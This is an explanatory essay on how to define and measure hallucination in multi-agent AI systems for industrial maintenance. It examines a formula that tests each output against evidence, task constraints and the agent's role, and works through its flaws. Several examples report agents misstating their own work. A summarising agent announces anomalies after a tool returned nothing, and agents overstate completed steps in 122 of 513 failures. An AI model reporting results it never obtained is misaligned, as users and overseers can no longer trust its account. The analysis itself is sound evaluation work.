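# Defining hallucination by consistency with evidence, task constraints and role

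## What does it mean to call an output unsupported?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is an output from a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) that sounds well founded but isn't. Researchers disagree about what an output should be founded on, such as a document the user supplied, the model's training data or the facts. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination for teams of AI agents that do industrial maintenance work. It treats hallucination as a yes-or-no property, which an output has if it is inconsistent with the evidence so far, the constraints of the task or the role of the agent that produced it. The definition borrows its key terms from linguistics, and the word "hallucination" had already changed its meaning several times before this paper used it.

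### One source, three outputs

Suppose the maintenance log for a building's cooling plant contains the entry "On Monday a technician replaced the water pump on Chiller 6." A language model has to report on the log, and it writes a different sentence in each of three attempts.

- "Someone worked on Chiller 6 on Monday." If the log is true, this has to be true as well, so the log entails it.
- "Nobody touched Chiller 6 on Monday." This cannot be true if the log is, so the log contradicts it.
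- "The old pump was leaking." Perhaps it was, but the log leaves the matter open. The verdict is neutral, meaning that the evidence neither entails nor contradicts the sentence.

Each of these sentences is a claim, a single statement that a checker can judge supported or unsupported on its own. The log is the evidence set, the material the checker judges the claim against. Real outputs usually combine several claims, which someone has to separate before checking them. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a news article reports that a company took in $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations. A model's fluent two-sentence summary says that the company exceeded expectations with $2.1 billion and that its chief executive praised the strong performance. The revenue figure is right, but the other two claims contradict the article.

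"Unsupported" therefore covers both contradiction and neutrality, where the evidence neither confirms a claim nor contradicts it. The claim about the leaking pump is neutral, which makes it harder to judge. A helpful colleague might well have said it, and it might be true, but nobody could confirm it from the log.

The number of claims that count as neutral also depends on how strictly one reads "entails". In the strict sense, a text entails a claim only if the claim is true in every possible circumstance in which the text is true. In the loose sense, a text entails a claim if an ordinary reader of the text would take the claim as true. The log does not strictly entail "The pump on Chiller 6 needed replacing", since the technician may have replaced a good pump by mistake, but most readers would accept the claim.

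Software for checking outputs is mostly based on work on the loose sense. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed people a photo caption such as "Two dogs are running through a field". They asked for one new caption definitely true of the photo ("There are animals outdoors"), one that might be true ("Some puppies are running to catch a stick") and one definitely false ("The pets are sitting on a couch"). They collected about 570,000 labelled pairs of captions. Assigning such labels is called natural language inference, or NLI.

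Even for simple sentences, judging whether one contradicts another can require an assumption about what they describe. Suppose one sentence reports that a boat sank in the Pacific, and another that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The wording doesn't show whether they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues point out that the sentences contradict each other if they do, and are neutral if they don't.

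### How the word changed

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception without an external stimulus (*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, 2026). Computer vision researchers adopted the word around 2000 in a positive sense. According to Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta's *AI Hallucinations* (2024), it described software that made a blurry image more useful by inventing plausible extra pixels.

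"Hallucination" became a criticism later, with machine translation. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used "hallucinations" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Readers could spot these without a precise theory of evidence. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes them as much rarer than hallucinations in summaries or question answering, and hard to observe unless someone slightly alters the input.

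In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained any span of words that the document did not support. Trained annotators marked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Between 73% and 79% of the summaries from each of four systems contained a hallucination, as did 77% of the summaries written by BBC journalists. Presumably the journalists were not inventing details but drawing on things they knew about the story that the article left out. The test counts unsupported details as hallucinations even when they are true.

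Maynez and colleagues also split hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that isn't there. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) restated the split in terms closer to logic in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, and their wording became the usual one. In their version, intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output can't be verified or refuted from it. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If an article on COVID-19 vaccines never mentions China and the summary adds that China has begun clinical trials, the addition is extrinsic. Intrinsic output, defined this way, corresponds to the contradiction label and extrinsic output to the neutral label.

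The two versions differ slightly. One system in the 2020 study called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", although the article named him only as a candidate. Maynez and colleagues classed this error as intrinsic because it mixes up people and offices that the article mentions. But the article doesn't contradict the claim that Khan had once been mayor, so the error looks extrinsic under the later wording.

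The word later spread to false statements in general with the arrival of chatbots, which answer questions without a source document. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's 2023 definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI algorithm. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses the word for plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if the model knew it, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The model had no source document to misrepresent. The paper also notes a common rival definition, which is text not grounded in the training data or the prompt.

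*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes something like that rival view and redefines extrinsic hallucinations as outputs inconsistent with the model's training data. The term now has two meanings, so rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from different papers may not be comparable.

Most recently, *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended the definition from statements to actions. It counts an agent's action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or what the agent can currently observe. In one case, an agent has finished messaging Mike and needs to open a conversation with Mark. Its click fails and the screen still shows Mike's conversation, but the agent carries on as if the click had worked and sends Mike the message about Mark's password. An action is not true or false in itself, but this one makes sense only if Mark's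 conversation is open, which can be checked against the screen.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish hallucinated actions from merely wrong ones. For example, clicking a button that does not exist is a hallucination, but going to the wrong page because the agent doesn't know the website is only an error. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) draw the line less carefully in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*. Their definition covers much of what can go wrong with an agent, because it includes any "fictitious or erroneous operations" in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication that are driven by overconfidence.

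Maleki and colleagues collected 333 definitions of hallucination from fourteen databases and found no consistent one. They also report objections to the word "hallucination" because a language model has no senses to be deceived, and because the metaphor links software faults to schizophrenia, which may add to the stigma of the illness. Alternatives such as "confabulation" and "fabrication" have existed for years but have not replaced it.

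### Faithful and correct are different things

This history has mixed up two properties, faithfulness and factual correctness. An output is faithful if the given source supports it, even if the source is wrong, and factually correct if it agrees with the world, whether or not the source covers the subject.

An example from Bang and colleagues shows the difference between being faithful to a source and being factually correct. The user supplies a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Mars" would be faithful to the document but false. The model answers "Paris", which is correct but unfaithful, so Bang and colleagues count it as a hallucination.

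They also describe a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, it answers Tokyo in 2021. The answer is out of date and therefore incorrect, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. Someone who uses "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood would probably disagree with them about both answers. Which source of truth should take priority is a separate dispute, but a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

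### Agents, steps and roles

An agent here is a language model that can use tools. Most designs follow a loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced. The model writes a thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, and then takes an action, such as a search. The tool returns an observation, which the model reads before writing its next thought. In the paper's question-answering experiments, the tool was a simple interface to Wikipedia with three commands. One returned the first five sentences of a page, another found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and the third submitted the answer.

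Access to evidence changed how the model failed. Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from the looping model, which had tools, and 50 from a model that only reasoned. Hallucinated facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only model's failures and none of the looping model's. But faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same step, accounted for 47% of the looping model's failures and 16% of the other model's.

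The loop matters for checking support mainly because it adds to the evidence set. At each step, the set consists of the observations returned so far, so a claim that is unsupported at the second step may be well supported by the fifth.

Badave and colleagues study systems in which several agents have different jobs. One fetches sensor data, one models the state of the equipment, one does forecasting and other analysis of data over time, one handles work orders, and one writes the final answer. An agent's role is what it is assigned and permitted to do and say. If the forecasting agent issued a work order, that would be a scope error, an act outside its role, even if the order were correct. A trajectory is the ordered record of every agent's thoughts, actions and observations.

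In one trajectory from their dataset, Trajel, the user asks whether there were anomalies in the water flow of Chiller 6 during a week in April 2020. The sensor agent downloads the data and confirms that it includes the right measurement. The forecasting agent runs an anomaly detection tool, which returns an empty reply. The summarising agent then tells the user that there were anomalies. Anyone who saw only that answer would have no reason to doubt it. Like the leaking pump claim, this claim is neutral with respect to the tool results, because an empty reply is evidence neither for nor against an anomaly.

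### Why a yes-or-no definition, and how to score it

A predicate is a function that returns true or false. For example, "is even" is true of 4 and false of 7. A hallucination predicate takes an output and whatever we check it against, and returns true if the output contains a hallucination.

This definition is useful because it lets reviewers count hallucinations. Human reviewers found them in 153 of 224 Trajel trajectories (68.3%), and the rate for individual models ranged from 52.4% to 81.0%. Comparing these rates is only worthwhile if the reviewers applied the same test throughout. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the lack of an agreed definition as one reason rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues raise the same concern about reports that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%".

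A true-or-false label for hallucination doesn't show how serious the problem is. An output with one wrong date and a wholly invented report are both labeled "true". If one unsupported claim is enough for that label, longer outputs will also tend to receive it more often. Suppose each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported. An output with 10 claims would then be labeled a hallucination about 18% of the time, and one with 50 claims about 64% of the time, even though the error rate per claim is the same.

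Yes-or-no labels also allow a standard set of scores for automatic detectors. Badave and colleagues compared their human reviewers with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether an output hallucinates. Their published figures imply these counts:

| | Human: hallucinated | Human: not hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucinated | 141 | 36 |
| Judge: not hallucinated | 12 | 35 |

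Precision is the share of the judge's flags that were right, here 141 of 177, or 0.797. Recall is the share of actual hallucinations the judge caught, 141 of 153, or 0.922. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.855. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because a high F1 is easy to get when most of the items are hallucinated. A "detector" that flags every trajectory has a recall of 1.000, a precision of 0.683 and an F1 of 0.812.

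AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, is harder to inflate in this way. It applies to detectors that score each item, and it equals the chance that a random hallucinated item scores higher than a random clean one. A detector that guesses or flags everything gets 0.5.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge and the humans agreed on 176 of 224 trajectories, or 78.57%. But both labeled most trajectories "hallucinated", so they would have agreed on about 60.62% even if their labels were independent. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (78.57 − 60.62) ÷ (100 − 60.62), or 0.456.

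People don't always agree about support either, even on photo captions. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of about 57,000 of their pairs and computed Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's but works for more than two raters. It was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, the category the leaking pump example falls into.

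## How does the three-part definition work?

Badave and colleagues wrote their definition as a formula, and most of its symbols stand for things a checker can look up in the record of a run. The runs come from a simulated industrial site that Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built in *AssetOpsBench* from the sensor readings of four chillers and two air handling units and about 4,200 maintenance work orders. They also wrote 141 questions and requests about the equipment for AI agents to handle.

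Badave and colleagues count four of the agents as specialised: the sensor agent, the forecasting agent, the work-order agent and the failure agent. The work-order agent writes code to search the maintenance records, and the failure agent matches the ways a machine can break down to the sensors that would detect each one. Badave and colleagues also apply the definition to the summarising agent, though they don't count it as specialised.

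### The symbols

Badave and colleagues write step t as sₜ = (aₜ, τₜ, αₜ, ωₜ), where aₜ is the agent, τₜ is its thought, αₜ is its action and ωₜ is the observation the tool returns.

The evidence set Eₜ = {ω₁, …, ωₜ₋₁} contains every observation from before step t. It leaves out the current observation because the agent writes its thought and chooses its action before the tool returns a result. If an agent guesses a temperature and the tool then returns the same value, the guess was still unsupported when the agent made it. The set also leaves out earlier thoughts. If the failure agent speculates at step 2 that a bearing is worn, the work-order agent can't use that speculation as evidence at step 5.

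K is the task specification, which covers the task's goals, constraints and allowed scope. The user's question specifies some of this, such as the machine, the site and the dates. K also includes the steps the task requires, but a checker usually has to infer those. The only fixed rule about their order is that the forecasting agent depends on the sensor agent.

A checker who has only a question's wording can easily infer the wrong expected answer. Patel and colleagues wrote a description of the expected answer to each of their questions. Two of the questions about Chiller 9 look much alike, and their wording doesn't show that they call for opposite responses. One asks for the chiller's predicted energy consumption in the week of 27 April 2020. The expected answer is that the data don't allow a forecast, because the chiller drew no power from 20 to 25 April and so wasn't running. The other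 asks for a forecast of the following week's energy use, based on data from the week of 27 April, and its expected answer includes the forecast.

The last symbol, role(aₜ), stands for the mandate of the agent acting at step t. AssetOpsBench's closest equivalent to a written mandate is a description of each agent's expertise. In one version of the system, a language model reviews every plan before the agents carry it out. It is instructed to reject any plan that gives an agent a step outside that agent's expertise.

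### The formula

The hallucination predicate, h, combines these parts:

h(gₜ | Eₜ, K, aₜ) ≡ (gₜ ⊭ Eₜ) ∨ (gₜ ⊭ K) ∨ (gₜ ⊭ role(aₜ))

Here gₜ is the thought or action the agent generated at step t. The symbol ⊭ means "is not consistent with", and ∨ means "or", so a thought or action counts as a hallucination if it fails any of the three tests.

Badave and colleagues use "consistent" to mean something closer to "supported". An output is consistent with X if every entity, value and claim in it is "contained in or semantically entailed by" X. If X is a set of constraints, the output also has to satisfy them. This is much stricter than ordinary usage, in which two statements are consistent if both could be true. For example, "The old pump was leaking" is consistent with the maintenance log in the ordinary sense, because nothing in the log rules it out. But it fails Badave and colleagues' test,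 because the log neither contains nor entails it.

Only the part about constraints makes much sense for the role, because an agent can keep to its job description while reporting a temperature, but the job description can't entail the reading.

The notation may also confuse readers who know some logic. Logicians normally put the premises to the left of ⊨ and the conclusion to the right, so they would put the evidence on the left and the output on the right. Badave and colleagues put the output on the left. Read in the usual way, gₜ ⊨ Eₜ would mean that the output entails the evidence, and almost every summary would fail because a summary contains less information than its source. For example, "Someone worked on Chiller 6 on Monday" doesn't entail the log's statement that a technician replaced the chiller's pump.

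Logicians also use the symbol to mean that a structure on the left satisfies the sentences on the right. This meaning suits the task and role conditions fairly well, since an output can satisfy a constraint. For the evidence condition, the reader has to swap the two sides.

### Five types of hallucination

Badave and colleagues divide hallucinations into five types. The examples in this table are invented.

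| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What a checker needs besides the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | A claim contradicts the true data | The water is at 7°C and the agent reports 17°C. | The true data |
| Referential | The agent refers to something that appears nowhere in the earlier steps | "As the vibration test showed, the motor is sound", when nobody ran such a test | The earlier steps |
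| Logical | A conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, even if they are correct | "Overheating chillers show high pressure, and Chiller 9 shows high pressure, so it is overheating." | The premises, which may be in earlier steps |
| Procedural | The agent skips, reorders or invents a required step, or claims to have finished one that isn't in the record | "I have compared both weeks", when the agent downloaded data for only one | The earlier steps and the task specification |
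| Scope | The agent acts or makes a claim outside its role | The sensor agent announces, correctly, that a bearing needs replacing. | The agent's role |

Human reviewers recorded 247 instances of these types in Trajel. Procedural hallucinations were the most common (95), followed by factual (65), scope (49), logical (21) and referential (17). More than one type appeared in 48.7% of the hallucinated trajectories.

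Badave and colleagues say that a checker needs the earlier steps to detect referential and logical errors, the earlier steps and the task specification to detect procedural errors, and all of these plus the role to detect scope errors. But some errors can be detected with less context. The fallacy about Chiller 9 is visible in a single sentence, and a checker who knows that the sensor agent isn't supposed to diagnose faults can spot the scope error without reading the rest of the run.

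The types also match the three conditions in the formula only roughly. Procedural errors correspond to the task specification and scope errors to the role, which leaves the other three types for the evidence. But identifying a factual error requires comparing a claim with the true data, and the formula includes what the tools have returned but not the true data.

The LLM judge's prompt describes the types differently from the formal definitions. It describes a scope hallucination as answering a different question or changing the target of the task, which would break K whichever agent did it. It limits referential hallucinations to references to entities, systems or tools that don't exist, whereas the formal definition also covers references to a real sensor that no earlier step had mentioned.

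The prompt has fields for the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but not for each agent's role. A judge with only this material would have trouble detecting that a correct diagnosis came from the wrong agent, unless the agent's name suggested its role.

### From steps to a trajectory

A step-level detector gives five yes-or-no answers for each step, one per type. The trajectory counts as hallucinated if any answer is yes, so one yes among the 20 answers for a four-step run is enough.

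This rule makes sense if one invented result could send a technician to the wrong machine. But it makes false alarms more likely on long runs, just as outputs with more claims are more likely to contain an unsupported one. If a detector had an independent 1% chance of wrongly answering yes each time, it would raise at least one false alarm on about 33% of eight-step runs without hallucinations.

The rule doesn't allow for corrections either. If an agent misreads a temperature at step 2 and corrects itself at step 3, the whole trajectory still counts as hallucinated. The instructions for human reviewers are more lenient, because they treat self-correction as a sign of adaptive reasoning. A reviewer who followed them could accept a trajectory that counts as hallucinated under the rule.

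### The Chiller 6 run

Badave and colleagues illustrate the definition with the four-step run in which the summarising agent reported anomalies after a tool returned an empty reply. The user had asked about Chiller 6's condenser water flow at a site called MAIN in the week of 27 April 2020.

| Step | Agent | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor | Download the week's data for Chiller 6 | A message that the data are in a file, with the file's path |
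| 2 | Sensor | List the measurements in the file | A list that includes condenser water flow |
| 3 | Forecasting | Run anomaly detection on the water flow | Empty |
| 4 | Summarising | Give the final answer | "Yes, anomalies were detected", with the right machine, measurement, week and site |

The first three steps are fine. At step 3, for example, the forecasting agent has to give the tool a file and a measurement. The file path appears in the first observation and the name of the measurement in the second, so the evidence contains both. No observations support step 1, but the machine, site and dates in its action all come from the user's question.

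In step 4, the record stores the final answer as an observation, although the summarising agent wrote it and no tool returned it. The formula applies only to thoughts and actions, so a checker has to treat the answer as part of the action. A checker who relied on the field's name would treat the invented anomalies as evidence. Similar confusion may explain why human reviewers located 11 hallucinations in observations, where the definition doesn't allow for any.

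When the answer counts as part of the action, the evidence set for step 4 is a message about a file, a list of measurements and an empty reply. None of them contains or entails an anomaly, so the report fails the evidence condition. Badave and colleagues interpret the empty reply as a silent failure of the tool, which leaves open whether there were anomalies. The empty reply may instead have meant that the tool found none, in which case the evidence would contradict the report and the report would still fail.

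The report would also fail if the water flow really had been anomalous. Suppose the tool failed in two versions of the week, one in which the flow dropped sharply on the Wednesday and one in which it stayed steady. The downloaded files would differ, but none of their flow readings (up to 672 per file, one for every fifteen minutes) ever appears in the trajectory. The agents would see the same file message, list of measurements and empty reply in both versions. Because the evidence, task and role would be identical, the formula would give the same result, even though the summarising agent would have been right by luck in the first version.

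A checker could open the file to see which version was real. That would show whether the report was correct, but it would not mean the summarising agent had any better reason to write it.

The report meets some of the constraints in K, since it covers the right machine, measurement, week and site. But the task also requires an anomaly check, and "yes" implies that the check produced a result. Badave and colleagues therefore label the report a procedural hallucination, because it presents the task as complete when the tool returned no valid result. This label depends on inferring that K requires the agents to finish an anomaly check before answering, which the user never said. The inference seems safe, because the agents had no other way to find the answer.

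The role condition is harder to apply. In AssetOpsBench, the summarising agent's job is to combine the other agents' responses into a final answer. Adding a finding that no other agent made is arguably outside that job, though Badave and colleagues don't label the report a scope error. The verdict is the same either way, because the report has already failed the other two tests.

They give the report a second label, factual, for asserting an anomaly that was never found. This label is questionable because, by their definition, a factual hallucination contradicts the true data, and nothing in the trajectory shows what the water flow really was. The label fits better if we read the report as claiming that the agents had detected anomalies, since the record shows that they hadn't. "Referential" would also be reasonable, because the summarising agent's thought mentions "the results" when there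 weren't any. Careful checkers could disagree about the labels and still agree that the report is a hallucination.

Reports like this one are not rare. Patel and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 read 881 trajectories and name up to two failures in each that an existing list of 14 failure types didn't cover. In 122 of the 513 failures it named, the agents overstated what they had completed.

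### Faithful tools and honest failures

Badave and colleagues assume the tools give accurate readings. They restrict their analysis to hallucinations that come from the models' own limitations, so if a broken thermometer reads 40°C and an agent repeats the figure, the agent hasn't hallucinated. Without this assumption, a checker would have to verify every observation before using it as evidence.

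The assumption is fairly realistic for the sensor data. Patel and colleagues deliberately left gaps and flat stretches in the readings, but they attribute these mainly to machines that ran intermittently or seasonally, not to faulty sensors. A long run of zeros from Chiller 9 probably means the chiller was off.

Even a faithful observation may not match what the agent asked for. Patel and colleagues give their agents sample exchanges to learn from. In one, an agent requests three hours of readings from July 2016, but the reply covers a week in March and April 2025, presumably because of a mistake in the prompt. The reply includes its own dates, so an agent that then described the data as readings from 2016 would be hallucinating.

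The assumption is weakest when one agent uses another as a tool. In one version of AssetOpsBench, a supervising agent sends requests to specialised agents and receives their answers as observations. Those answers come from language models and may contain hallucinations. If a checker treats them as faithful, it counts a specialist's hallucination as evidence for what the supervisor says next.

Badave and colleagues also distinguish hallucination from failure. They instruct reviewers to count an agent's failure as a hallucination only if there is clear evidence that the agent fabricated information. Repeating a step or taking a roundabout route isn't enough. Under the LLM judge's prompt, choosing a suboptimal tool or correctly reporting a limitation doesn't count as hallucination either. The judge still sometimes mistakenly labelled an agent's report of a tool error as a factual hallucination.

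By this standard, the forecasting agent in the Chiller 6 run did not hallucinate when its tool returned nothing. The summarising agent could also have avoided hallucinating by telling the user that the check had produced no result. The run would still have failed, because the user would have had no answer, but the evidence would have supported the report. "No anomalies were detected" would have been literally true but misleading, because most readers would take it to mean that the check had worked and the water flow was normal.

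The rule about failure is hard to reconcile with the formula when an agent skips a required check and makes no claim about it. The formula counts the omission as a hallucination because it breaks K, but a reviewer who followed the instructions would have to let it pass because the agent hasn't fabricated anything.

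## Does the formula pick out the right outputs?

Read literally, the formula labels almost everything an agent writes as a hallucination, and in a few situations it accepts almost anything. Badave and colleagues presumably didn't intend either result. Their reviewers found no hallucination in 71 of the 224 trajectories, which would have been impossible if they had applied the formula word for word. But people need a definition most when they disagree about a case, so it matters which parts of this one need only a charitable reading and which need rewriting.

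### The empty first step

The evidence set for a step contains only earlier observations, so it is empty at step 1. An empty set entails only statements that are true whatever the facts, such as "the pump is on or it isn't". Any first thought with real content therefore fails the evidence test.

The Chiller 6 run, for example, opens with the sensor agent's thought that it needs the chiller's history for the requested week. The thought is sensible, but it fails the test because no observation has mentioned the chiller or the week yet. Since a trajectory counts as hallucinated after one failed test, the formula would give a hallucination rate of 100% for any set of runs that begin with the agent thinking about the question.

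The obvious fix is to count the user's request as support for claims too. The LLM judge's prompt already does this by accepting anything grounded in the "prompt, observations, or available tools". The sentence introducing the formula is also looser than the formula. It describes a hallucination as a deviation from what is "warranted by" the evidence, the task and the role, which most readers would take to mean all three together.

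The request should count as evidence only of what the user asked. If a user asks why Chiller 6 overheated on Monday and it didn't overheat, the agent shouldn't be able to cite the question as evidence that it did.

### Three tests for every claim

Under the formula, the evidence, the task description and the role description must each entail an output. Neither the task nor the role description can entail a temperature reading. So if a tool returns a water temperature of 7°C and the agent reports it, the formula classifies the accurate report as a hallucination, as it would any other accurate temperature reading.

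A charitable reader would test claims against the evidence and use the task and role only as constraints. The formula then accepts the 7°C reading, but it's still too strict for claims that draw on several sources. In the Chiller 6 run, the first tool reply gives the path of a saved file without naming the chiller. We know the file holds Chiller 6's data only because the agent's request named it, and the evidence set leaves out the agents' actions. The evidence set should therefore pair each reply with the tool call that produced it. It can still leave out the agents' thoughts, since only the call records something the agent did.

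The formula also leaves out background knowledge. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues give the example of "There are Algerians in Paris" and "There are Algerians in France". Almost any reader would infer the second sentence from the first, but only because they know that Paris is in France. An agent needs similar knowledge to recognise "ChillerCondWaterFlow" as a measurement of condenser water flow.

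### Missing facts and misfiled sentences

The factual type of hallucination depends on the true data, which the formula leaves out. The formula still flags every factual hallucination if the tools are faithful and entailment is strict. Faithful tools give true observations, and true observations can't strictly entail a false claim. But the formula doesn't distinguish factual hallucinations from other kinds.

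This guarantee fails under loose entailment. If the technician in the maintenance log had replaced a good pump by mistake, "The pump needed replacing" would be a factual hallucination by definition, but it would pass the formula's evidence test. Some factual hallucinations would then not count as hallucinations under the formula.

The definition could be repaired by redefining the factual type as a claim that contradicts the evidence, or by adding the missing facts to the definition. Liu and colleagues require anyone who measures hallucination to specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (the part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source prevails when two disagree). A checker who has both a world and a view can record separately whether a claim is false and whether it goes beyond what the model saw.

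A smaller problem is that the Chiller 6 record stores the final answer as an observation, so the formula, read literally, doesn't apply to the sentence that the user read. It can still flag the summarising agent's thought, which mentions "the anomaly findings".

The reviewers evidently didn't limit themselves to the formula here. Of the 179 hallucinations they assigned to a part of a step, 58 were in the response, which the formula doesn't mention. Under a better rule, the checker would test everything a model wrote and accept as observations only what a tool returned, whatever the field is called.

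### Actions, plans and guesses

Entailment holds between statements that can be true or false. A command to download a file, a plan to compare two weeks and a question about which pump failed are neither true nor false, so strictly speaking, no evidence could entail them.

A checker can test the claims that an action takes for granted. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that has to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The page has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but the agent tries to click a Submit button. Liu and colleagues extract the claim that such a button exists, which the page's code shows to be false. If the agent had understood the page correctly but made a poor choice of button, they would call it a planning error rather than a hallucination.

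Deciding how much an action assumes is harder. Clicking "Confirm Payment" assumes that the button exists, but arguably it also assumes that the amount is right and that the user still wants to pay. If all of these assumptions count, nearly every mistaken action rests on some false claim, and hardly any mistakes can be classed as planning errors.

A checker could count only what has to be true for the action to be possible, plus anything the agent states outright in its thought. But it would then miss some mistakes. The agent that sent Mike the message meant for Mark took an action that was possible, so the checker would catch the mistake only if the agent had also written that Mark's conversation was open.

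Guesses need different treatment from assertions. "The bearing may be worn" can be true or false, but it claims much less than "The bearing is worn". Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim. A checker who ignored the "may" would wrongly flag ordinary troubleshooting, since an agent usually has to consider that a bearing may be worn before investigating it. But if hedged claims always passed, an agent could get any invention accepted by adding "possibly". A reasonable test is whether the evidence gives any reason to raise the possibility.

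### When the evidence contradicts itself

Suppose the sensor tool reports that Chiller 9 was running at noon on Tuesday, and the work-order system reports that it wasn't. In classical logic, the system most textbooks teach, these two reports together entail every statement, as a four-line proof shows.

1. Chiller 9 was running. (The sensor tool reported this.)
2. Chiller 9 was running or the pump caught fire. (This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement needs only one true part.)
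3. Chiller 9 was not running. (The work-order system reported this.)
4. The pump caught fire. (Line 3 rules out the first part of line 2, which leaves the second.)

The same argument works for any statement, not just the one about the fire. Logicians call this explosion. The argument is usually named after the philosopher C. I. Lewis, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits William of Soissons with discovering it in the twelfth century.

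Because of explosion, a single contradiction disables the formula's evidence test. Observations accumulate, so the contradiction stays in the evidence set for the rest of the run. Every later claim then passes, even though the contradiction is a sign that the records are unreliable.

The assumption of faithful tools rules this out in theory, because two true statements can't contradict each other. But according to the same encyclopedia entry, databases often become inconsistent through data-entry mistakes or because they combine several sources. We also can't rely on cleaning the data first, because no general algorithm detects every logical falsehood.

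In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't entail every statement. We can use such a logic without believing that the chiller was both running and not running. According to *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (2024), Nuel Belnap proposed his version for a computer that answers questions from a database, where information might be contradictory or missing. In this logic a statement can be true, false, both or neither, and we can read these values as what the database's sources have reported.

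In our example, "Chiller 9 was running" is both true and false, and "the pump caught fire" is neither true nor false. Line 2 is true because its first part is true. Line 3 is true because the statement it denies is false. But line 4 is not true, so the last step of the proof fails.

That step uses disjunctive syllogism, the rule that lets us infer B from "A or B" and "not A". Relevance logics, which require a conclusion to have something to do with its premises, mostly block explosion by rejecting this rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic*, this is one of their most controversial features. Rejecting the rule would be awkward in maintenance work, where a technician who knows that the fault is in the valve or the pump, and finds that the valve is sound, will conclude that it's in the pump. A checker without the rule would mark that conclusion as unsupported.

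Adaptive logics offer a compromise. We use the rule by default and withdraw any conclusion that turns out to depend on a contradiction. In 1970, Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed another approach, which divides the evidence into the largest possible groups that are free of contradiction. Suppose the evidence about Chiller 9 also includes a temperature of 7°C. Both groups then contain the temperature, but one contains "running" and the other contains "not running".

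Rescher and Manor accept a conclusion if it follows from at least one group. This rule blocks the claim about the fire, but an agent could report that the chiller was running, or that it wasn't, and pass without mentioning the conflict. For detecting hallucinations, it seems better to require that a claim follow from every group. The claim about the temperature would still pass, but neither claim about the chiller's status would. The agent could still write that the sensor tool and the work-order system give conflicting records, because that is true whichever record is right.

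Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, combined a paraconsistent logic with an LLM judge. For each statement, they asked the judge separately whether it could verify the statement and whether it could refute it. The judge relied on its own knowledge, without documents. In their example, the judge could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it.

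They then applied the system to 228 statements about the safety of medicines and 712 more that followed from them. It found 92 contradictions, corresponding to medically significant errors such as the inference that opioids are not addictive. The contradictions didn't spread to the rest of the collection, but the logic guarantees this, so the more useful result is that they pointed to real mistakes.

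Asking the judge two questions also improved its F1 (averaged over the possible labels) by about six percentage points on two sets of factual questions. But the judge abstained when its two answers conflicted or it was uncertain, so some of the improvement may have come from skipping hard cases.

### Saying nothing, and guessing correctly

A blank output contains no claims, so it passes the evidence test however little evidence there is. "There were anomalies or there weren't" also passes, because any evidence entails it.

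The formula is mostly right not to count silence as hallucination, since we want an agent with no basis for an answer to say nothing or admit that it has none. But ranking systems by hallucination rate alone would put a system that never answers first, so a ranking also needs a measure of usefulness. Agents don't currently seem to fail by staying silent. Among the Trajel runs with complete quality records, reviewers found hallucinations in 90.0% of those that failed to complete the task and 2.3% of those that completed it. Hallucination and task failure overlap as measures, though, because claiming to have finished an unfinished task is itself a procedural hallucination.

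Relevance logics would rule out the empty statement about anomalies, because they require a proof to actually use its premises. Adopting such a logic hardly seems worthwhile when these statements don't mislead anyone.

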